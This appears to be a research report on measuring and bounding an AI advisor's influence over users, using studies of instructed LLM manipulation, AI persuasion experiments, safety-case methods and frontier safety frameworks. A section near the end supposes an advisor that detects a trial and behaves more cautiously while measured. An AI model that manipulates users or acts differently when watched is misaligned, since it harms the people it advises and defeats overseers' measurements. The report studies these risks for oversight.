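2. The swap may change how often people click on several items. Counting only the change for the item that used to come first can leave out some of the effect but cannot exaggerate it.
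3. If what one user sees does not affect what another clicks, the average effect of swapping the items for individual users equals the effect of swapping them for everyone.

Therefore P ≥ β, where P is performative power and β is the average change in how often people click on the item that used to come first.

They applied this argument to a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who had estimated that showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second adds 0.0048 clicks per impression (one display of the advertisement). Performative power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.0048 per impression. People clicked on advertisements in the second position 0.02326 times per impression, so the lower limit is about 21% of this baseline. The same argument applied to the Powermeter results gives a lower limit of 0.27 clicks per search, from moving the first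 result down two positions.

These lower limits are not enough for a safety case, because the assessor needs an upper limit. An upper limit has to cover replies that nobody has tried, and a chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of them.

Even a lower limit can be too high if the assessor tries many versions and reports the one with the largest estimated effect. Suppose 20 versions of the advice have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. The highest estimate will still average about 5.6 points. The assessor should test the best-performing version again on new people and use the lower end of the new confidence interval as the lower limit.

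Hardt and colleagues do derive an upper limit from their model of people who change their own features to win a favourable decision:

P ≤ 2LΔγ,

where Δγ is how much more a favourable decision is worth than a person's best alternative, and L is the largest change in outcome that one unit of effort can produce. The factor of 2 allows for a person who has already moved as far as possible in one direction and then moves equally far in the other. But people in this model choose rationally, unlike investors who picked a worse fund because a chatbot recommended it.

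We can set some upper limits on an advisor's influence without a theory of persuasion. Suppose only 30% of jobseekers open the illustrative advisor, and the operator cannot raise that share, for example by sending more notifications. If those jobseekers do not affect anyone else, the advisor can change the outcomes of at most 30% of jobseekers. Restricting what the advisor can display also limits its influence, since an advisor that must list courses alphabetically cannot move the highest-paying provider to the top. Such limits are usually loose, but they apply even to messages that nobody has tested.

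### Telling a model to manipulate people

Google DeepMind tested deliberate manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or stated a preference between two invented health supplements.

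The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the *explicit-steering* condition, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the *non-explicit-steering* condition, it also had a hidden goal, but had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Participants in both of these conditions exchanged at least five messages each way with the model. The control group read a set of cards instead.

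The percentages in this table come from the study's counts of participants. The rows for changing sides include only people who initially disagreed with the position that the model or cards promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
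| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Conversations about policy and finance changed beliefs much more than they changed behaviour. Neither the difference in donations nor the differences in behaviour in the health studies were statistically significant. The behavioural results are also hard to interpret as steering, because the petition always matched the participant's final view and the bonus money went into whatever investment strategy the participant had settled on. Someone could therefore resist the model's argument, sign a petition for the other side and still count as having taken action.

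The model's total influence is hard to judge because the control group read cards that also argued for one side. The table shows how much more a conversation influenced participants than one-sided reading material did, so the effect might be larger compared with no information at all. Using cards as the control probably mattered most in the health studies, where they took the form of user reviews and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics, perhaps because of its safety restrictions.

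Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. These cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour on policy. People were less likely to adopt the model's position after it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to do so after it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

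An automated judge identified the manipulative cues with 94.8% accuracy on clear examples but only 57.3% on a set of difficult ones. Even with a perfect judge, a transcript review would show only how an advisor tries to influence people. The assessor has to measure outcomes to learn how much it succeeds, because a model that uses few manipulative cues can still steer people.

The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in the UK and the US were often similar. Results on one topic did not reliably predict results on another. A test of financial advice in the UK would therefore be weak evidence about job-search advice in India.

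### Purchases, opinions and human experts

A chatbot that steers people can also affect how they spend real money. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal studied conversational shopping assistants in a controlled experiment with 265 people. Each participant had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. A control group used ordinary online search. The others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items within their budget.

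People with the steering chatbot spent over €1 more on average than the control group, but they did not buy better-rated products. Zac and Gal report that participants did not notice the manipulation. People who used any of the chatbots trusted them less than the control group trusted search, yet spent more, so low trust does not show that a chatbot has little influence. Each group had only about 66 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

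Disclosure may not prevent such steering. In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book, and the researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted these books, about 61% of people chose one. Warning people and adding a "Sponsored" label lowered the figure to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate was much lower, at 40.7%, when the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its persuasive intent.

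Greubel and colleagues also found no detectable benefit from disclosure. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that their choice would affect a payment to another participant, who played the bank, but they did not know which choice would trigger the payment. A clearer warning may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its effect on political attitudes by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). An assessor can count disclosure as a partial safeguard if tests of the actual wording support doing so, but should not assume that disclosure removes the advisor's influence.

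The assessor also cannot assume that a skilled human advisor sets the upper limit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. Elite debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did.

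The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage in debates seems to come from supplying more information faster. Debaters typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. An operator might therefore reduce the influence an advisor could have by limiting the length and speed of its replies. The experiment does not establish an upper limit on the influence of an advisor restricted this way, because another model or strategy might be more persuasive in 50 words.

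The choice of which outcome to measure matters as much as the choice of model. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people signing real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The models and strategies that most increased support for a petition did not reliably produce the most signatures. To find out how far its advisor could steer enrolments, the employment service should measure enrolments, because a survey of jobseekers' opinions of the courses could miss the effect.

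### From paid participants to real jobseekers

These experiments show that current models can steer people substantially when instructed to, but not that deployed advisors are doing so. Their figures also can't be applied directly to deployed advisors.

The effects could be smaller in practice than in the experiments, because researchers paid people to take part and often required them to keep talking. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* says such engagement may be hard to achieve at scale outside paid surveys, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* notes that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot or leave. If instructions to promote a provider changed the course choice of 25% of jobseekers who talked to the illustrative advisor, but only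 a fifth of all jobseekers talked to it, the instructions would change the choices of 5% of all jobseekers.

Participants also had less at stake and fewer ways to check what they heard. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities, and barred people in the policy studies from leaving the browser window to look anything up. A jobseeker can spend a week thinking about a course and ask her counsellor or a friend about it. Most of the reported effects come from choices made during or just after a conversation, so some might fade. Choosing a course is only the first step towards a job, so a 20-point shift in enrolments need not cause a 20-point shift in employment.

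Other features of these experiments could make the measured effects too small. Greubel and colleagues used a model picked partly for its speed, and left it to find its own arguments. A company could measure which arguments work and refine them over millions of conversations. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can generate many possible replies and select the most persuasive, and that it does not tire and can return to a person as often as is useful. An advisor that someone consults for months, and that has information about her debts and past rejections, has opportunities to persuade her that none of these short experiments gave the model.

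Ethics also limits what researchers can test. Akbulut and colleagues say they could not justify causing real harm, and they leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work. An unscrupulous operator may find those people the easiest to steer. Most of the experiments also tested arguments and arrangements separately, but a deployed advisor can both choose which courses to list first and argue for them.

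The experiments may therefore overstate or understate how far a deployed advisor could steer people. The reasons for expecting overstatement apply most strongly to a brief encounter with a stranger's chatbot, and less to an advisor that people seek out and use repeatedly, such as the employment service's. An assessor should not treat the published effects as an upper limit for that kind of advisor.

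*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) notes that earlier research on persuasive chatbots relied on paid participants in laboratories, and argues for field experiments. The employment service could run one without pushing anybody towards a bad choice. It would pick two providers whose courses are equally good and cost the same, then randomly instruct the advisor to promote the first to some consenting jobseekers and the second to others. If 35% of the first group and 15% of the second enrolled with the first provider, switching the instruction would have changed that provider's enrolment rate by 20 percentage points. Jobseekers might resist more if one course were plainly worse, so the result would not show how far the advisor could steer people against their interests. It would also be a lower limit on the advisor's power over enrolments, since a different instruction might move more people.

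## Writing a bound on influence into a safety case

The safety case has to say that the limit on influence applies only to one version of the job-search advisor, and only to the people, outcome and comparison that the trial covered. Otherwise readers can't tell when the limit has stopped applying. New instructions, for example, could make the advisor far more influential than it was in the trial.

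### A specimen claim

Suppose some course providers pay the employment service for each enrolment, and the service wants to show that its advisor does not push people towards them or away from them. (The service, the providers and all figures about them remain illustrative.) Jobseekers did not ask the advisor to influence this choice, so the service limits influence in both directions. Its top-level claim might read:

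> Version 4.2 of the advisor, with the instructions filed on 1 March, changes the share of newly registered jobseekers who enrol with a paying provider within three months by at most 4.9 percentage points in either direction. This is compared with withholding the advice from jobseekers who can still look for help elsewhere. The bound has a 95% confidence level, which covers sampling error only.

Each part of this wording closes a loophole. Without the date of the instructions, a developer could rewrite them and still cite the trial. The wording includes "newly registered" because the service might otherwise apply the limit to people who had been out of work for years, none of whom took part in the trial.

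The service could have claimed that the advisor has no influence on the choice of provider, but no trial could support that. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe the same choice for cyberattacks. A developer can claim that a system poses no risk, which leaves readers with little confidence in the argument, or that the probability of damage above a given amount is below a given figure, which is easier to support. They explain the two numbers involved by analogy with a weather forecast. A prediction of a sunny day is a claim about the weather, but if such predictions are right 95% of the time, that percentage describes the forecaster's method. In the specimen claim, the 4.9 points describe the advisor's influence, and the 95% describes the reliability of the trial's method.

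### Sub-claims and the findings that would overturn them

The top-level claim holds only if seven smaller claims hold.

| Sub-claim (illustrative) | Evidence | Finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The service deployed the version it tested | Logged fingerprints of the model and its instructions | An instruction in use that the log does not contain |
| 2. Chance alone decided who saw the advice | Records of the random draw, and arms with similar work histories | Arms of 11,000 and 10,400 people after an even draw |
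| 3. Nobody in the withheld arm saw the logged advice | Display logs and counsellors' access records | Counsellors opened the logged recommendations |
| 4. Enrolment records are accurate, and at most 3% are missing in each arm | A national course register, searched by staff who don't know the arms | Errors that are more common in one arm, or more missing records |
| 5. Among people with records, the arms differ by less than 2 points | A 90% interval within the limit, from an analysis fixed beforehand | An independent reanalysis whose interval crosses the limit |
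| 6. One person's advice does not affect another's enrolment | A comparison of areas with and without the advisor | Advised people fill courses that then turn others away |
| 7. The influence has not grown since the trial | A standing holdout | A later comparison that shows an effect above the limit |

A safety case must explain why its evidence supports its claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published template for cyberattack safety cases for offering evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack. In the second row, the evidence is that the arms have similar work histories. The argument is that a faulty draw would probably have made those histories differ, and that a fair draw would produce arms as unequal in size as 11,000 and 10,400 in fewer than one trial in 20,000.

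The third column lists *defeaters*, the safety engineering term for specific reasons why a claim might be false or unsupported. Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. It treats a claim, and every claim above it, as unsupported until somebody has refuted each defeater or explicitly accepted the remaining doubt. If nobody has checked whether counsellors opened the logged recommendations, the top-level claim is unsupported even if the confidence interval in the fifth row is narrow.

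Barrett and colleagues suggest first investigating the defeaters that are most likely to prove true, easiest to check, or most disruptive to the rest of the argument. The service could compare the sizes of the arms in minutes, whereas a comparison of whole areas might take a year, so it should compare the arm sizes first.

They also recommend several rounds of criticism, by the team that writes the case, by colleagues who did not work on it, and by outsiders. One outside review of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident, and a participant credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. Their checklist for reviewers includes *equivocation*, using a word in a stricter sense near the top of an argument than lower down. This could easily happen with "influence". If the service's summary says that the advisor has little influence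 on jobseekers, readers will think of all the jobseekers' choices, but the evidence concerns only an average effect on one kind of enrolment.

### Working out the combined bound

Suppose the service assigned 11,000 people to each arm, and about half of each arm enrolled with a paying provider. Among people with enrolment records, the 90% interval for the difference between the arms lies within 2 points of zero. But 3% of each arm have no record. In the worst case, all the missing people in one arm enrolled with a paying provider and none in the other arm did. The average effect could then be as large as

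0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.0494,

or about 4.9 points in either direction. Most of this comes from the missing records. Even an unlimited number of participants and an estimate of exactly zero would leave a limit of 3 points. If the service traced two-thirds of the missing people, so that only 1% were missing, the limit would fall to about 3 points without enlarging the trial.

People in the withheld arm could also consult other chatbots. Suppose 75% of the advised arm used AI advice about courses, and so did 40% of the withheld arm. The exposure gap is 0.35, and

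0.0494 / 0.35 = 0.141,

so the limit is about 14 points for people whose use of such advice depended on the draw. They make up 35% of jobseekers. Another 40% would have used AI advice in either arm, and 25% in neither.

The trial provides little evidence about the 40%, who matter if the assessor wants to know how all such advice together affects jobseekers, compared with having none. If the 40% respond like the people whose use depended on the draw, the limit on this larger effect is 0.75 × 14.1, or 10.6 points. Without that assumption, AI advice could have changed the choice of every one of them, so the limit would be 40 + 4.9, or 44.9 points.

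| What the limit covers (illustrative) | Limit | What it assumes about people the trial could not observe fully |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the arms among people with records | 2.0 points | Nothing, but it leaves out the missing people |
| Average effect of showing the advice to everyone | 4.9 points | Nothing about the missing people |
| Average effect on people whose use of AI advice depended on the draw | 14.1 points | The conditions for dividing by the exposure gap |
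| Effect of all such AI advice compared with none | 10.6 points | People who would use it anyway respond like the others |
| Effect of all such AI advice compared with none | 44.9 points | Nothing about people who would use it anyway |

Dividing by the exposure gap assumes that advice from elsewhere has the same effect as the advisor's own, which is the most doubtful of the method's conditions here. Suppose rival chatbots also steer people towards the paying providers, and raise enrolment with them by 30 points among the 40% of the withheld arm who use a chatbot. That adds 12 points to the withheld arm's rate, so the advisor could add up to 16.9 points to the advised arm's rate while the difference between the arms stayed within 4.9. Because only 75% of the advised arm use AI advice, the effect on those users could be as large as about 23 points, well above the limit of 14 obtained by dividing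 by the exposure gap.

The gap is also an estimate. If the service measured use by surveying 1,000 people in each arm, the 90% interval for the gap would be about 32 to 38 points. Dividing by the lower end raises the limit to nearly 16. The result then depends on two limits, each with a 5% chance of error, so the assessor can claim only 90% confidence that both hold.

None of these figures gives an upper bound on the share of people whose choice the advice changed, because opposite changes cancel out in an average. They also don't cover any other outcome, enrolments after the three months, or what the advisor could do with new instructions.

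### Correcting the record of successful forecasts

A bound can also help with the problem that makes outcome records unreliable, which is that an advisor's forecasts may come true because people saw them. For this purpose, the assessor needs a different kind of limit. Return to the forecasts of whether jobseekers will be in work after six months, and let P₁(f, y) be the share of people with forecast f and outcome y when the service shows the forecasts. P₀(f, y) is the share when it logs the forecasts but does not show them. Suppose the total variation distance between these two joint distributions is at most ε:

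½ Σ |P₁(f, y) − P₀(f, y)| ≤ ε.

Then showing the forecasts can change the average of *any* score between 0 and 1 by at most ε. The average changes only because some combinations of forecast and outcome become more common and others less common, and the increases and decreases in probability each add up to at most ε. The average rises most if every combination that became more common scores 1 and every one that became less common scores 0, and that rise is at most ε.

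The hit rate is bounded, since each correct forecast counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0. The squared error of a forecast between 0 and 1 is also bounded. A logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes without limit, so ε does not restrict how far it can move.

A limit on the average effect does not give this protection. In the next example, the advisor's forecasts are no better than coin tosses until people see them.

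| Illustrative shares of jobseekers | Forecasts logged but unshown | Forecasts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "in work", in work | 25% | 40% |
| Forecast "in work", out of work | 25% | 10% |
| Forecast "out of work", in work | 25% | 10% |
| Forecast "out of work", out of work | 25% | 40% |
| Employment rate | 50% | 50% |
| Hit rate | 50% | 80% |

The average effect on employment is zero because encouraging forecasts helped as many people into work as discouraging ones kept out, yet the hit rate rises by 30 points. The distance between the two joint distributions is ½ × (15 + 15 + 15 + 15), or 30 points, so a limit on ε would have revealed the problem.

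The assessor can estimate ε from a trial that logs each forecast before randomly deciding whether to show it. The mix of forecasts is then the same in both arms apart from chance. For a yes/no outcome, ε is the average size of the effect across the forecast groups, ignoring its direction. In the earlier illustrative trial, encouraging forecasts raised employment by 8 points and discouraging ones lowered it by 5. With half of jobseekers in each group, the average effect was only 1.5 points because the two effects partly cancelled. The estimate of ε is 6.5 points, which is also how much showing the forecasts raised the hit rate.

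Suppose a larger trial bounds the effect at 3 points in each forecast group among people with payroll records, and 3% of outcomes are missing in each arm of each group. By the same calculation as before, ε is at most 0.97 × 3 + 3, or about 5.9 points. Suppose the forecasts later have a hit rate of 66% among people who all saw them. If nobody had seen them, the hit rate would have been between about 60% and 72%. During the trial, the assessor could score the unshown forecasts directly. The bound is for the much larger set of records from people outside the trial, provided that they resemble the people in it and the advisor has not changed.

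The correction works best for an advisor with little influence. If the advice raises employment by 15 points, ε must be at least 15, and an advisor with a hit rate of 66% could have scored anywhere from 51% to 81% if the service had not shown the forecasts. If an advisor is effective, the service should therefore keep a standing holdout group and score its unshown forecasts directly.

The forecasts used to calculate ε must also be as detailed as those used in the score. If the assessor treats forecasts of 60% and 80% as a single "will be in work" group, opposite effects on the two can cancel out, and the resulting ε does not limit changes in squared error. Even without display, jobseekers could ask another chatbot, so the correction does not remove the influence of similar forecasts from elsewhere.

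### An advisor that reacts to measurement

All of this assumes that the advisor behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. A capable system might detect a trial, for instance because jobseekers mention a survey they just filled in, and give more cautious advice until the trial ends. It could do this without planning to deceive anyone, if caution during tests had earned better ratings in its training data.

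Developers already treat a related ability as a warning sign. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a "stealth and situational awareness" level for models that can discover relevant facts about their deployment and get around basic oversight. Without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that a model at this level would significantly undermine human control. It then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from internal use of the model.

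Hiding the assignments from an advisor, and having it write every forecast before the draw, prevents it from making better forecasts for one arm than the other. But once a jobseeker replies to a recommendation, the advisor can tell that she sees it, so hiding the assignments protects the logged advice better than the rest of the conversation. It also doesn't prevent the advisor from behaving differently throughout the trial than it would outside it.

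A standing holdout makes measurement continuous. If the advisor starts steering people after its approval, outcomes in the advised and withheld groups will diverge, and the service will detect a large change sooner than a small one. Suppose it advises 100,000 jobseekers a year and withholds advice from 5% of them. An 80% chance of detecting a sudden 10-point effect would require about 4,100 people, or two weeks of registrations, plus three months for the enrolments to appear. Renewing the original 2-point limit among people with records would require about 113,000 people, or 14 months of registrations plus the same three months, and the service would be relying on old evidence until then.

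Independent records prevent the advisor from changing the measurement instead of the outcome. The course register meets this condition if the advisor cannot edit it and does not help match people to their records. The estimates in the safety case should also be independent of the advisor. Barrett and colleagues suggest estimating how likely each sub-claim is to be true with a version of the Delphi method in which language models act as the experts, exchanging reasons and revising their estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but it doesn't make them independent. If the experts and the advisor are built on the same model, they may share the same mistakes about the advisor, so the experts could agree on a wrong estimate.

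The hardest doubt to resolve is whether the advisor changes outcomes that nobody chose to record. An advisor might not change enrolments but still make people less willing to consult a counsellor, or less confident in their own judgement. Adding participants would not reveal this. The assessor can choose some extra outcomes at random after people have received the advice, such as changes in debt or working hours, so that the advisor cannot have prepared for them. But this covers only outcomes that a register or survey can capture.

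Barrett and colleagues had a similar difficulty with new kinds of cyberattack. Because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, the safety case they examined relied on monitoring after release. They could not be sure that the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar attack in time, and its unfamiliarity also made the risk of missing it hard to assess. They suggest putting more weight on resilience. For the employment service, that would mean keeping enough trained counsellors to be able to switch the advisor off, and letting jobseekers undo a course choice.

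Restrictions such as a fixed alphabetical list of courses also help, because their effect doesn't depend on the advisor behaving normally during a trial. But they don't stop the advisor from arguing for a paying provider in conversation.

### How much confidence does "95%" express?

The 95% in the specimen claim covers only the fifth sub-claim, about the difference between the arms. To express confidence in the whole argument, an assessor would need a probability for each of the seven and a rule for combining them. Assurance 2.0 offers two rules. If p₁ to p₇ are the probabilities of the sub-claims, the *product* method gives

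p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇,

and the *sum of doubts* method gives a lower limit,

1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)].

If each sub-claim has a probability of 95%, the first rule gives about 70% and the second 65%. If the trial's sub-claim stays at 95% and the six others are each at 99%, the first rule gives about 89%. Barrett and colleagues say that both rules assume the sub-claims are independent, but only the first needs this assumption. The second doesn't, because the chance that at least one sub-claim is false can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. Strictly speaking, the trial's 95% doesn't belong in either formula, because it describes how often the method would give a correct limit over many trials, not the probability that this particular limit is correct.

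Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a small part of a cyberattack safety case, which claimed that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The argument had three main steps and four supporting assumptions. Barrett and colleagues invented probabilities for the steps: 60% for detecting the attack within a day, 90% for updating the safety case within five days, and 80% for taking the system offline within another day. With similar figures for the assumptions, the product rule gave 20% confidence in the claim. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the second rule gave zero.

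For the combined probability to reach 95% by either rule, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think that would be extremely difficult, and the seven components cover only a fragment of a much larger argument. They still recommend the exercise because trying to assign numbers exposes weak points in the reasoning.

The totals are hard to trust because, under both rules, adding any sub-claim that is less than certain lowers them. An assessor who lists every assumption therefore appears less confident than one who leaves out half of them. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments to compensate, but these bring back the subjective judgement that the numbers were meant to limit. They advise using absolute probabilities with caution, and mainly for less critical systems.

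The rules also assume that the argument needs every component. A second line of evidence can raise confidence if either line would be enough on its own. Suppose the randomised trial and a comparison of areas each have a 20% chance of giving a wrong answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. But if both rely on the same course register, one fault in it could make both wrong.

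In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan do not reject numbers, but they doubt that many of the quantitative methods used for other safety-critical systems will work for something as unpredictable as frontier AI. They note that both safety engineers and AI researchers accept qualitative arguments. Their main objection is to developers who test a finished system, find nothing wrong and declare it safe. They argue that aerospace systems are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the safety case.

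On this view, the specimen argument relies too heavily on its trial. The service should also explain why the advisor has little influence on the choice of provider. For example, it could withhold payment information from both the advisor and the people who write its instructions. That would give readers a reason to expect the influence to stay small between trials, though the advisor might still learn from public sources which providers pay. A named person should then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

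British safety regulation often requires whoever is responsible for a risk to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. An advisor could meet its 4.9-point limit and still fail this test if the service's operator knew of a cheap change that would halve the advisor's influence. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, which a regulator would do by adopting 4.9 points as the pass mark for every advisor.

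They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A precise-looking total could make this worse, since a manager who sees "96% confidence" may not ask where the figure came from. Leaving out all numbers would not help either, because an outside reviewer could not check a claim like "we are confident that the influence is small".

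The treatment of missing outcomes suggests a compromise, which is to widen the limit for a doubt when its worst case can be calculated and to describe the doubt in words otherwise. The worst-case calculation added 2.9 points to the limit, after which the argument no longer depended on the missing people. The assessor therefore did not have to guess the probability that they resembled the rest and multiply it into a total. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly advise that an argument meant to support a particular probability should derive it explicitly. An assessor can widen the limit in the same way for an uncertain exposure gap. No such calculation is available for the possibility that the advisor behaves differently outside trials, so the safety case should describe that possibility next to the limit and record who accepted it.

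### What current frameworks require

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to a published threshold for influence. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation in September 2025, and the current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably result in additional severe harm. Google DeepMind labels this level exploratory. The framework doesn't define a substantial change in percentage points or specify a confidence level.

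Google DeepMind requires a safety case for external release once a model reaches the critical level, and considers the risk acceptable without one below that level. Google DeepMind (2026) linked the level to its experiments on manipulation, which also supplied the results for Gemini 3 Pro's model card. Akbulut and colleagues, who report those experiments, acknowledge that standards for evaluating harmful manipulation are still at an early stage. The experiments estimate how far a model moved participants, but they do not set a limit on how far a deployed model may move its users.

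The framework also uses two different comparisons. It defines additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, but when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider that its own release may add little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. As with the job-search advisor and its rivals, several similar systems could each pass the second comparison even if their combined influence was large. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* regards the update as an improvement overall but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

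The framework classifies harmful manipulation as misuse, so it mainly covers people who exploit a model to manipulate others. This category would poorly fit an advisor that steers its users without anyone intending it. Google says its other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Commission and the EU's AI Board accept the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, though the Code says that following it is not conclusive proof.

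CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that these companies must always assess. The definition covers "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large numbers of people or at people who make especially important decisions (quoted in European Partnership for Democracy, 2025). For each risk, a company must develop scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring after release. It must also describe and justify its own criteria for accepting the risk. It then reports its assessment to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). A company could use a limit on influence as an acceptance criterion, though the Code does not prescribe one.

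The companies and regulators are still working out what these duties mean in practice. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the Code discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios, such as those involving chatbots or widely distributed AI-generated content. At a later meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about how people use released models. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the meeting also covered clauses that let a company change its safety approach because competitors have released potentially unsafe models. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

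No published safety case appears to state a limit, with a specified population, comparison and confidence level, on how much a deployed advisor changes its users' outcomes. The examples that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reviews mostly concern cyberattacks, weapons and models that deceive their developers, and the great majority of the analysis in them is qualitative.

The Code's safety duties fall on the company that provides the model, but the organisation that builds an advisor on it holds the outcome records. A model provider could not run the enrolment trial alone, because only the employment service can withhold the advice and look up who enrolled. The Code acknowledges that assessing a model's effects may require cooperation with the organisations that build on it, and a bound like the specimen claim would depend on that cooperation.
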